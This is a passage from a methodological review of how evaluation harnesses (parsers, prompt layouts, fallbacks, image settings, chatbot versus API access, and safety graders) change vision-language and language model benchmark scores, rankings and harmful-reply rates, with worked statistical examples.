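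| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B: LMMs-Eval | Qwen-2.5-7B: published | Llama-3.1-8B: LMMs-Eval | Llama-3.1-8B: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 53.89 | 54.28 | 64.49 | 67.01 |
| SciBench | 43.86 | 42.97 | 15.35 | 10.78 |
| CSBench | 69.01 | 69.51 | 62.49 | 57.87 |
| SuperGPQA | 29.24 | 28.78 | 21.94 | 19.72 |

The Qwen scores were all within a point of the published ones, but Llama's differed by 2.2 to 4.6 points. EvolvingLMMs-Lab counts differences of up to 5 points as acceptable. That is generous for Llama on SciBench, where the lab's score is more than 40% higher than the published one. A close match for one model is therefore weak evidence that the same setup will reproduce another model's published scores.

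VLMEvalKit users reported similar problems early on. OpenCompass's public list of bug reports includes one from March 2024 titled "The code for evaluating open question of MMMU is completely wrong", and another about a large gap between VLMEvalKit's accuracy for a model and the model's own figure. These are users' complaints rather than confirmed errors.

It's hard to say how common failed reproductions are. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 models. They found that users had difficulty reproducing reported results, but only 12 threads dealt with benchmark performance, and only 4 of those concerned multimodal models. The most common topics were getting access to a model and running it. Few people who download a model try to repeat its benchmarks, so the low count doesn't show that published scores are usually reproducible.

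Anyone who tries to reproduce a published score needs details that a results table rarely gives. For a video benchmark, these include the number of frames, how the software chose them, their resolution, the prompt template and the parsing rule. A difference in any of these could explain why a new score is 5 points lower than the published one.

### The same model through a chatbot

Researchers usually test commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to the model, but most people use the same models through a chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether both methods give the same results by sending identical text prompts each way to seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

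Wang and colleagues used nine text-only benchmarks. Six, including MMLU and GSM8K, tested general ability, and the researchers cut these six from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three measured social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They asked every question five times, each time in a new chat, with memory and personalization switched off. They also disabled web search, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to use it. They sent the API and chatbot prompts within seconds of each other and scored all the replies with the same code, which found an answer in 99.9% of cases.

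On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chatbot, with a standard error of 1.1 points. All seven systems scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. On individual benchmarks, the gap was sometimes much larger, and sometimes the chatbot scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API on the sycophancy test, which means the chatbot sided with users more often.

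The two methods also ranked the systems differently. Their rank correlation averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 through the chatbot.

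One possible cause is the system prompt, hidden instructions that a chatbot company adds before the user's message. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API requests for five systems. The replies then varied between repeated runs about as much as the chatbots' replies did, but the average size of the accuracy gap shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel out. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight tests.

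Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that each chatbot ran the same model as the API. If one didn't, part of the gap comes from different weights rather than the harness. The selected questions may also exaggerate the gap because they are the ones that best separate strong models from weak ones. But even with identical weights, a chatbot differs from the bare model because the company adds its own instructions and other software. The study used no images, so it doesn't show whether chatbots and APIs also resize photos differently.

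## Are these effects larger than the differences between models?

On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Haiku 4.5 through the API but lower through the chatbot. A change of software can reverse the order of two models only if it changes their scores by different amounts. A strict parser that takes 4 points from every model leaves their order unchanged. Ordinary harness effects are about as large as the gaps between the leading models, whose scores often differ by 1 to 4 points. When two models are 20 points apart, usually only an outright scoring failure can reverse their order.

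### Shifts that all models share

A simple statistical model treats the result of model m on question i in harness k as a sum:

y = μ + aₘ + hₖ + gₘₖ + qᵢ + e

Here μ is the overall average, aₘ is how far the model is above or below it, and qᵢ is how easy the question is. The harness's effect on all models is hₖ, and its extra effect on this particular model is gₘₖ. The last term, e, covers everything else, including chance and the way some questions suit some models.

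If models A and B answer the same questions in the same harness, the difference between their average scores is

gap = (a_A − a_B) + (g_A − g_B) + noise

The terms hₖ and qᵢ cancel, so only the g terms and noise can reverse the order. If the two scores come from different harnesses, as they do when a developer copies a score from a rival's paper, hₖ doesn't cancel and can also reverse the order.

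Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, measured both kinds of shift. ASTERISM is a benchmark of about 18,700 questions that require more than one image, mostly taken from 19 older benchmarks and all scored by one rule-based scorer. Cho and colleagues scored the same replies from 21 models with both this scorer and the older benchmarks' official code. The table shows how many points the official code raised or lowered accuracy, and how many of the 210 pairs of models changed places.

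| Benchmark | Questions | Average change | Range over the 21 models | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 63 | +3.3 | −1.6 to +17.5 | 17 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 198 | +2.7 | −0.5 to +10.1 | 5 |
| MV-MATH | 177 | +1.5 | 0.0 to +5.1 | 5 |
| DUDE | 73 | +0.3 | −5.5 to +8.2 | 5 |
| ReMI | 473 | −0.2 | −3.6 to +9.3 | 25 |
| MIRB | 107 | −2.3 | −10.3 to 0.0 | 8 |
| MMRB | 469 | −2.7 | −4.9 to −1.3 | 3 |
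| VLM2-Bench | 464 | −3.4 | −8.6 to 0.0 | 20 |

The average change in score can be a poor guide to how much the ranking of models changes. MMRB's code lowered every model's score, but by similar amounts, so only 3 pairs of models changed order. ReMI's code barely changed the average score but reversed the order of 25 pairs. It rejects some alternative correct answers and accepts some replies that hedge between several answers, so its effect depends on how each model words its replies.

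Across all eight benchmarks, the official code reversed the order of 88 of 1,680 model pairs, or about 5%. Many of those pairs may have been nearly tied. One question on the EMMA sample is worth 1.6 points, and a reversal counts the same whether the models were one question apart or ten. The number of reversals also depends on how close together the models' scores are. On DUDE, the changes spanned almost 14 points but reversed only 5 pairs.

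When the two scorers disagree, the common one is probably right more often. A person who judged 600 replies without seeing that scorer's decisions agreed with it on 599, but all 600 replies came from one model.

### A three-point lead on 1,000 questions

Suppose model A scores 3 points higher than model B on the same 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them exactly one of the two is right. Then A alone is right on 115 questions and B alone on 85. Count each question as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is

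√((0.20 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so A's lead is just statistically clear.

That calculation allows for the choice of questions but assumes a single prompt layout. Suppose that each model's score also varies from one reasonable layout to another, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the two models vary independently. The squared errors add up:

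√(1.4² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.2

The interval now runs from about −3 to +9, so A's lead is no longer clear. Even if A's true lead were 3 points, a new test with a different layout and different questions would put B ahead about 17% of the time.

Adding more questions would hardly reduce the total error. With 10,000 questions, the first error would fall to about 0.4 points, but the total would still be 2.9 points. Averaging each model's results over four layouts would reduce the total to 2.0 points with the original 1,000 questions.

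Whether 2 points is realistic depends on the model. Rosenthal and colleagues publish every score from their layout experiment. Across the 12 A-OKVQA layouts with capital letters, the standard deviation calculated from these scores is below 0.4 points for Gemma-3, LLaVA-OV, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, about 1.3 for Phi-3.5, 2.3 for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.4 for Qwen2-VL. If both models in the example had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the total error would rise only from 1.4 to 1.5. The example is also pessimistic in assuming that layout affects the two models independently, because any effect they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

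### How far apart are the leading models?

Cho and colleagues also publish a leaderboard of models from the autumn of 2026 on ASTERISM-Lite, a set of 400 of their hardest questions. The leaderboard score is the average of a model's scores in seven task categories. The last column shows the score recalculated with equal weight for every question.

| Model | Leaderboard score | Lead over the next model | Plain accuracy |
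|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | 3.8 | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 1.3 | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8% | 1.2 | 61.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.6% | 0.7 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.9% | 0.2 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 60.7% | 1.1 | 58.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 59.6% | 6.4 | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 53.2% | 4.3 | 51.0% |

The two averaging methods give different scores because one category has only 34 questions, while the others have 61 each, and these models do very well on the small one. Switching methods lowers every score by 1.5 to 2.3 points, which is more than most of the gaps between models, but it does not change the models' ranking.

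Several of these leads are uncertain even before accounting for the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 7.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 12.4. If the other comparisons have similar margins of error, a lead must exceed about 5 points for its interval to exclude zero. No gap between adjacent models in the top seven is that large.

### Typical effects and extreme ones

The next table sets the usual size of several harness effects beside the largest one measured.

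| What changed | Usual effect, in points | Largest effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Label style, with a tolerant parser (Ismithdeen and colleagues, MMStar) | below 1 for six of ten models | 3.3 |
| Layout, with exact matching (Rosenthal and colleagues, A-OKVQA) | below 1.3 for four of seven models, with capital letters | 87, over all 48 layouts |
| Fallback (Hasan and Lwowski) | 1 to 5 on most benchmarks | 22 |
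| Official or common scoring code (Cho and colleagues) | average shifts of 0.2 to 3.4 | 17.5 |
| Toolkit, with its own prompts (Lee and colleagues) | up to 3 on three of four benchmarks | over 55 |
| Tiles or whole photos (Vohra and Xu) | 11 to 15 for Claude and Gemini | 33 |

Most of the usual effects are between a fraction of a point and 5 points, the same range as the gaps between adjacent models at the top of ASTERISM-Lite. The exception is tiling, whose effect is so large that a reader would learn very little from comparing one model with tiles to another without them.

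The largest effects are far bigger than any gap on that leaderboard. But nearly all of them involve a failure that a tester could find by reading the replies, such as a parser that fails on a stray bracket, a fallback that supplies answers the model never gave, or a service that blocks the image. They are therefore a poor estimate of how much scores differ when two competent testers choose different harnesses.

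Most of the evidence on layouts and fallbacks also comes from small open models. Top-ranked models probably follow answer formats more reliably, so fallbacks should affect their scores less. Layout still changed GPT-5.2-mini's V\*Bench score by 4.2 points, though that is the gap between the best and worst of 48 layouts.

ASTERISM-Lite uses different questions from the harness experiments, so a closer comparison keeps the benchmark fixed. On MMBench, across the 12 layouts with capital letters, Qwen2.5-VL scored between 87.8% and 88.1% and always ranked first, 2.3 to 3.5 points ahead of the second-best model. The next three models were much closer to each other. With dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OV scored 85.54%, Qwen2-VL 85.46% and Phi-4 85.25%. Replacing the dots with colons put Qwen2-VL ahead of LLaVA-OV by 0.02 points, a difference of one prompt out of 4,876.

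In September 2025, the top three scores on the OpenVLM Leaderboard for a later version of MMBench were also within 0.3 points of each other. A layout change that moves even a steady model's score by that much is enough to change their order.

### How often do rankings change?

Rosenthal and colleagues report that pairs of models often change order across their 48 layouts, but this happens much less often when unusual layouts are left out. On A-OKVQA, only two of the 21 pairs among the seven models ever change order in the nine layouts that use capital letters without a pair of brackets (Gemma-3 with Phi-3.5, and Gemma-3 with LLaVA-1.5). Adding the three layouts with a pair of brackets, such as "(A)", raises the number to six. The four additional pairs all include Qwen2-VL, which often gave unreadable replies in those three layouts.

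A benchmark's own standard layout can be one of the bad ones. A-OKVQA's standard layout uses lowercase letters in brackets, and its model ranking has a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking from the average of all 48 layouts. PriDe, the correction that works from label probabilities, raises this to 0.89. On HRBench-4K, PriDe raises the correlation from 0.66 to 0.98. This again suggests that unreadable replies are a large part of the problem on A-OKVQA.

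Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in ranking when they changed only the fallback. A different model came first on MMMU under abstention, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). This is only partly reassuring, because five models make just ten pairs and several models rarely used the fallback.

Changing the parser had a clearer effect. When Hasan and Lwowski let ScienceQA's parser accept "The answer is (X)", Llama-3.2-11B gained 29.5 points. This moved it only from last place to fourth out of five, since the other models were well ahead.

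In their MMAD figures, the ranking of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Llama also reverses depending on the parser. Qwen scored 78.4% when the parser kept the last option letter in its output and 68.9% when it kept the first. Llama scored 74.1% with the official fallback, and the choice of letter didn't affect its score because it never wrote two. Eleven of MMAD's own scripts keep the last letter, which would put Qwen 4 points ahead, and the other two keep the first, which would put it 5 points behind. The second ranking is wrong both because keeping the first letter understates Qwen's score and because the fallback inflates Llama's.

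### Multiple-choice and open-ended rankings

Rosenthal and colleagues made a more drastic change on three benchmarks: they removed the options, let the models answer in their own words and had a language model judge the answers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was only 0.09 for A-OKVQA, compared with 0.52 for HRBench-4K and 0.67 for V\*Bench. Ignoring ties, this means the two formats ranked about 55%, 76% and 84% of the pairs in the same order.

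These figures are very uncertain because they come from only seven models. With so few, tau has to reach about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of the three is that high. The judge is another source of error, because it came from the same family as some of the tested models and Rosenthal and colleagues didn't check it systematically on every dataset.

More importantly, removing the options changes the task. A model that can't name an object may still recognise the name in a list or rule out the alternatives. A low tau is therefore evidence that the two formats measure different abilities, but it doesn't show how much results would differ between two harnesses running the same multiple-choice test.

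In one follow-up, Rosenthal and colleagues gave each model its own open-ended answer along with the options and asked it to choose. Most models scored higher than they had without options, but their ranking did not consistently return to the open-ended ranking, and scores still varied with the layout. Choosing a label is apparently a separate source of error, even when the model has already written an answer.

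### A statistical model that includes the harness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed better statistics for benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed questions of one benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is the model's performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have contained.

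The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy changes the answer in the worked example. With greedy decoding on a fixed set of 1,000 questions, A's 3-point lead in benchmark accuracy is exact, apart from any technical variation between runs. The standard error of 1.4 points applies to generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

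Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple one for right-or-wrong answers is

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + qᵢ

where p is the probability that model m answers question i correctly. The model is "mixed" because it treats aₘ as a fixed quantity to estimate and each qᵢ as a random draw from a population of questions. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1. Keller and colleagues applied their method to 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It usually gave narrower intervals than plain averages, at the price of more assumptions.

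The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. NIST reports that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logical fallacy question, but that the table questions differed more from each other. Evaluators who study harnesses also need this separation, because without repeated runs they can't tell whether an answer changed by chance or because of a new prompt.

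To cover the harness, an evaluator would add the two terms from the start of this section:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + hₖ + gₘₖ + qᵢ

On this scale, a shift shared by all models can change the gap between two models' scores without changing their order. A shift of −0.2 lowers one model's score from 50% to 45% but another's from 95% only to 94%. As before, only the term gₘₖ can reverse the order of two models. Adding a term for each pair of question and harness would account for effects that vary by question. For example, enlarging the image may matter only for questions about small print.

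Leaving out gₘₖ can hide the problem. Rosenthal and colleagues found that capital letters add about 6 points, but their regression estimates one average effect for all models, so it can't show which models gained. *TRIAGE* (2024), a text-only benchmark of ethical decisions in mass-casualty simulations, tested every model with three kinds of prompt and three variations in syntax. Its analysis let the effect of the prompt differ by model, but not the effect of syntax, so it would treat a syntax that confused only one model mostly as noise.

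Collecting the data is harder than applying the formula. An evaluator has to run every model in the same large set of harnesses, because two toolkits give only one difference for estimating how much toolkits vary. Parsers and fallbacks are easy to include, since the evaluator can rescore stored replies. Someone also has to decide which harnesses belong in the population and how much weight to give an unusual choice such as Roman numerals. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related method to divide the variation in published scores among architecture, benchmark, contributor, deployment and their interactions.

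### Reporting the best of several settings

So far the layouts have been chosen at random, but a developer can also try several and publish the best score. Suppose two models are equally good and their scores vary between layouts with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one developer tries ten layouts, the best score will be about 3.1 points above that model's average. If the other developer tests only one arbitrary layout, the first model will appear to lead by about 3 points on average. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the false lead would be about 0.6 points.

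The A-OKVQA scores show how the choice of layout could reverse the ranking of two real models. Phi-3.5 beat Gemma-3 in 11 of the 12 layouts with capital letters, by 1.5 points on average over all 12. But Gemma-3's best score was 78.62%, and Phi-3.5's score with dots and commas was 76.92%. A developer who published only those two genuine results would show Gemma-3 ahead by 1.7 points.

None of these experiments measures how often developers choose settings this way, and developers can have honest reasons for choosing a particular layout. For example, a model trained on one layout may perform badly with another that its users will never see. Choosing the layout using a separate benchmark removes most of the unfair advantage.

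Selection can also happen without intent to mislead. Developers have much more reason to search the replies for parser errors when their own model scores surprisingly badly than when a rival's does. Llama's 44.8% on ScienceQA justified such a search, but the same parser also failed on 7% to 34% of the other four models' replies, so repairing it for Llama alone would have made the comparison unfair to them.

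## What can go wrong in a safety evaluation?

Developers usually look for parser errors when a score is surprisingly low. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, a low score is good news, so they may not notice the error that caused it. Whether a harness error makes a model look safer or more dangerous depends on what the test measures and on how the scoring code treats replies it can't use.

### Three kinds of safety test

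A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as solve expert problems in virology. A high score suggests more danger, so a parser that misses correct answers makes the model look less dangerous than it is, while a fallback that guesses makes it look more dangerous.

A refusal test sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. If the scoring code counts an empty reply as a refusal, the model gets credit for safety without having declined anything.

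A reliability test measures how well a model does a job in which mistakes can hurt people, such as reading medical images or guiding a robot. If the evaluation software misses a correct answer, the model looks less reliable than it is, which is at least a cautious error, but a lucky guess by the software's fallback makes the model look more reliable than it is.

A useless model can also have a low rate of harmful replies. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested models that decide what a robot should do next. On single-image tasks, RoboBrain2.0-3B chose to go ahead with only 0.4% of the harmful requests, the same share as GPT-6 Astra. But it failed to go ahead with 96.2% of the safe tasks, compared with 41.7% for Astra. A model whose replies the parser couldn't read would show much the same pattern under the formulas used for these figures.

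### Refusals, blanks and service errors

The table shows what happens if the code marks each of these replies "wrong" in a capability or reliability test and "not harmful" in a refusal test.

| What happened | Dangerous capability | Refusal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Understates danger | Correct | Counts a refusal as a mistake, even a sensible one |
| The reply hit the token limit | Understates danger | Overstates safety | Understates what the model could do with more tokens |
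| The service blocked the request or failed | Understates danger | Credits the model with the service's block or failure | Correct for that service, but not for the model |
| The model couldn't read the image | Understates danger | Can overstate safety | Correct for that image setting |

Refusals can make a capability test useless. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all the long-horizon tasks and nearly all the biosecurity tasks in benchmarks run by LatchBio, a biology software company. Scoring those refusals as failures would make the model look weak, even though the test had barely measured its ability. Refusals can also be rare. In *PentestEval* (2025), a text-only benchmark of security testing, they affected 6 of 648 runs in the two stages where they occurred, and the researchers reran those six.

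Developers can avoid the problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 to test the model's ability to run influence campaigns, and reported separately that the fully trained model refused. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills without its production safeguards. Outside testers may not have access to these versions. For them, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording whether safeguards were on, but acknowledges that no robust way to avoid unintended refusals exists. It does not cover refusal testing itself.

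Scoring code can easily miss a refusal. According to IntuitionLabs, when Claude declines a request, the service returns a normal success response with the stop reason "refusal", so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as an ordinary reply. Developers can also have the service retry declined requests on another model. With that option on, a harness would report a score based partly on the second model's answers.

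A blank reply has several possible causes. Reasoning models can use up their token limit before they start to answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a text-only study, 42 of 234 first replies (18%) were empty. With higher limits and a retry, 1.8% to 5.4% were lost. If 18% of the replies in a refusal test were blank and 10% of the rest were harmful, counting the blanks as refusals would lower the reported rate of harmful replies from 10% to 8.2%. But some blanks are refusals. In *GVS5H* (2026), a coding study, six of the nine runs in which Fable 5 produced no code were safety refusals.

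Some scoring rules don't separate a model's refusals from provider blocks and service errors. The main rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts all three as refusals, and never counts a reply shorter than ten characters as harmful. Service errors don't protect users. Provider blocks do, so they belong in a test of the whole service, but they are little evidence of how the model itself behaves.

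Missing replies can leave a safety result very uncertain. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) paired photos with short texts, such as a banknote with "I am going to print a million of these." Microsoft Azure's content filter blocked some of GPT-5's replies. The published percentages imply that 63 of 80 replies remained, 2 of them unsafe, for a rate of 3.2%. Counting the 17 missing replies as safe would give 2.5%, and counting them all as unsafe would give 24%. Neither extreme is likely, but the remaining replies don't give a reliable estimate of the rate for all 80, because the filter probably blocked the requests that looked most harmful.

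The choice of rule can also affect one model far more than the others. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks text models to choose between two options, one of them safe. One configuration of Gemini chose neither option in 44.5% of its replies, while the other seven models and configurations did so in less than 5%. *ManagerBench* treats a missing choice as an evaluation error, but code that treated it as the safe choice would have made that configuration look much safer.

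Graders can also return blank verdicts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a language model sorted 4,065 apparent refusals by type but gave no label for 4% of them. The researchers labeled these "other", and a manual check suggested that most replies in that category were safety refusals. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that if a reasoning grader runs out of tokens and the code reads its blank verdict as "safe", every harmful reply will pass.

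In medicine, how a refusal should be scored depends on the purpose of the test. *JMed48k* (2026) uses questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions and marks refusals, unreadable replies and service errors as wrong. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer and explained that the figure was missing. Such a reply earns no marks in an exam, but it is much better than a confident guess in a hospital.

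### When the model can't read the image

A model may pass a refusal test because it couldn't read the text in an image. This is an inference from Vohra and Xu's reading test, which didn't include harmful content. On images 4,096 pixels wide, GPT-6.1 Sol needed letters 8.5 pixels tall when OpenAI's "high" setting shrank the image, but only 4 to 6 pixels at full size.

Suppose the harmful part of a test question appears in a photo of that size, in letters 7 pixels tall. Sol would usually read it at full size but usually miss it at the "high" setting. If Sol then replied that it couldn't make out the text, a grader would mark the reply safe, so Sol would look safer at "high" because that setting removed detail.

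The error goes the other way when the image contains a hazard the model is supposed to notice. If a user asks "May I drink this?" and the model can't read the word "bleach" on the bottle, it may say yes. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested models on everyday situations of this kind. The models did worse without the images, especially on the unsafe cases.

Noe and colleagues had people judge whether each model had recognised the image, separately from whether its reply was safe. In 38 replies, the model had clearly misread the image. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, 4 were safe and useful, and 9 were unsafe. A grader that only separates safe from unsafe would pass 29 of them. But the unsafe rate was 24%, about twice the rate for all the image questions, so misreading an image didn't make these models safer overall, though the comparison is rough with only 38 cases.

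Reading failures might also explain part of a result in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026). Vision-language models gave harmful replies to 47% of its requests when the harmful content was mainly in the text, and to 32% when it was mainly in the image. The researchers conclude that the models base their safety decisions mostly on text. A model that understood less of the image would produce a similar gap, and the two groups of requests may differ in other ways.

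Testers can check whether a model's reply depends on the dangerous detail by changing that detail in the question or image and seeing whether the reply changes. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) did this with eleven vision-language models. When a change made an unsafe situation safe, the models adjusted correctly in only 30% to 58% of cases. Testers can also catch some losses of image detail. For example, Claude's service can reject an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it.

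### How grading mistakes change the harmful-reply rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a safety grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it marks harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it marks harmless. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, then

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In an invented set of 1,000 replies, 67 (6.7%) are harmful. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 54 of the harmful replies and 47 of the 933 harmless ones, for a measured harmful rate of 10.0%. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 64 harmful replies and 93 harmless ones, for a rate of 15.7%. The second grader misses fewer harmful replies, but its rate is further from the true one because it wrongly flags more of the harmless replies, which are far more common.

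Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The earlier correction for grading errors, with "harmful" in place of "correct", turns both 10.0% and 15.7% back into 6.7%. Both *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample with known labels.

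When harmful replies are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the tester measured the first grader's 95% specificity on 100 harmless replies, the standard error is 2.2 points. Changing the specificity by that much in either direction moves the corrected rate from 6.7% to about 4% or 9%.

A grader can greatly overcount harmful replies when few replies are harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its grader with human labels on 500 replies. The grader caught 183 of 186 harmful replies but also flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. At those rates, it would flag about 15% of replies as harmful in a set where only 2% were.

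The correction can also fail. If the reported rate is below the grader's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers raise similar points, replaced negative estimates with zero. An estimate of zero then means only that the grader couldn't detect a rate that low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an insensitive grader flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

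Safety graders, like graders of correct answers, can be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the same grader's accuracy against human labels ranged from 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on replies from Gemma-27B. Half the replies in that comparison were harmful, so a coin toss would have scored 50%.

### The same replies, scored by several graders

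Noe and colleagues had two models grade the same 400 replies to image questions, with and without the image and a reference answer. Human raters marked about 11% of the replies unsafe. GPT-4o, given both the image and the reference answer, flagged roughly 25%. It caught 70% of the unsafe replies, but only 30% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. Many of its false alarms were safe but curt replies, such as a bare "no", that differed from the longer reference answer. Gemini-3-Flash, given the image but no reference answer, flagged only about 6%.

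*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) rescored the replies of 12 vision-language models to Korean safety questions, using GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B as graders and combining their verdicts in different ways. The table gives the average rate of harmful replies on the benchmark's two parts.

| Rule for calling a reply harmful | Culture-specific questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano says so | 21.4% | 33.1% |
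| Qwen3-235B says so | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Either says so | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Both say so | 13.8% | 19.2% |

The grader that was stricter on one part was more lenient on the other. The choice of rule also changed the order of the models. On the general questions, Kendall's tau between the "either" ranking and the Qwen3-235B ranking was only 0.52, which means that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models swapped order. The models with the highest and lowest rates stayed the same under all four rules, but Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects the rates and not the order is too strong.

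Other multimodal studies found close agreement between graders. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both read and generate images, three graders and a group of human raters ranked the models in the same order. Cui and colleagues rescored five models with two other graders, and no score changed by more than 1.5 points. The design of *EmbodiSafety* helps explain this. Ordinary code first checks whether the model chose the right type of response, such as refusing or asking for clarification. The grader receives only the replies that pass, along with a reference answer, which limits how much it can change the score.

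Text-only studies show how a plausible total can hide poor grading. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight graders to 1,040 stored replies from two Llama models, of which human labels counted 48 (4.6%) as harmful. These are the results for four of the graders:

| Grader | Harmful replies caught, of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, of 992 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
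| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies, but its total was closest to the human total because its false alarms offset its misses. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, so the differences between their totals came from the other 112.

Keyword matching did fairly well there, but in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector marked fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones. A Claude grader agreed closely with a human on a sample of the same replies (kappa 0.86). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM graders were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated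 fields such as finance.

Even the wording of a single grader's instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six text models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies with 12 differently worded prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful-reply rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate and MiniMax M2 always had or shared the lowest, but models in the middle changed rank.

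Most of that change came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by at most 5.4 points in any other category, and by 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. Zhang had no human labels for these replies, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

There is very little direct evidence of this kind for multimodal safety tests. The experiments on image questions described here compare graders, but don't isolate the effects of image size, token limits or parsers on a safety score. The same gap exists for dangerous-capability tests such as VCT, a virology benchmark with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes VCT. The size of harness effects on ordinary image benchmarks is only a rough guide, because safety tests draw more refusals and blocks.

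### When a score is close to a threshold

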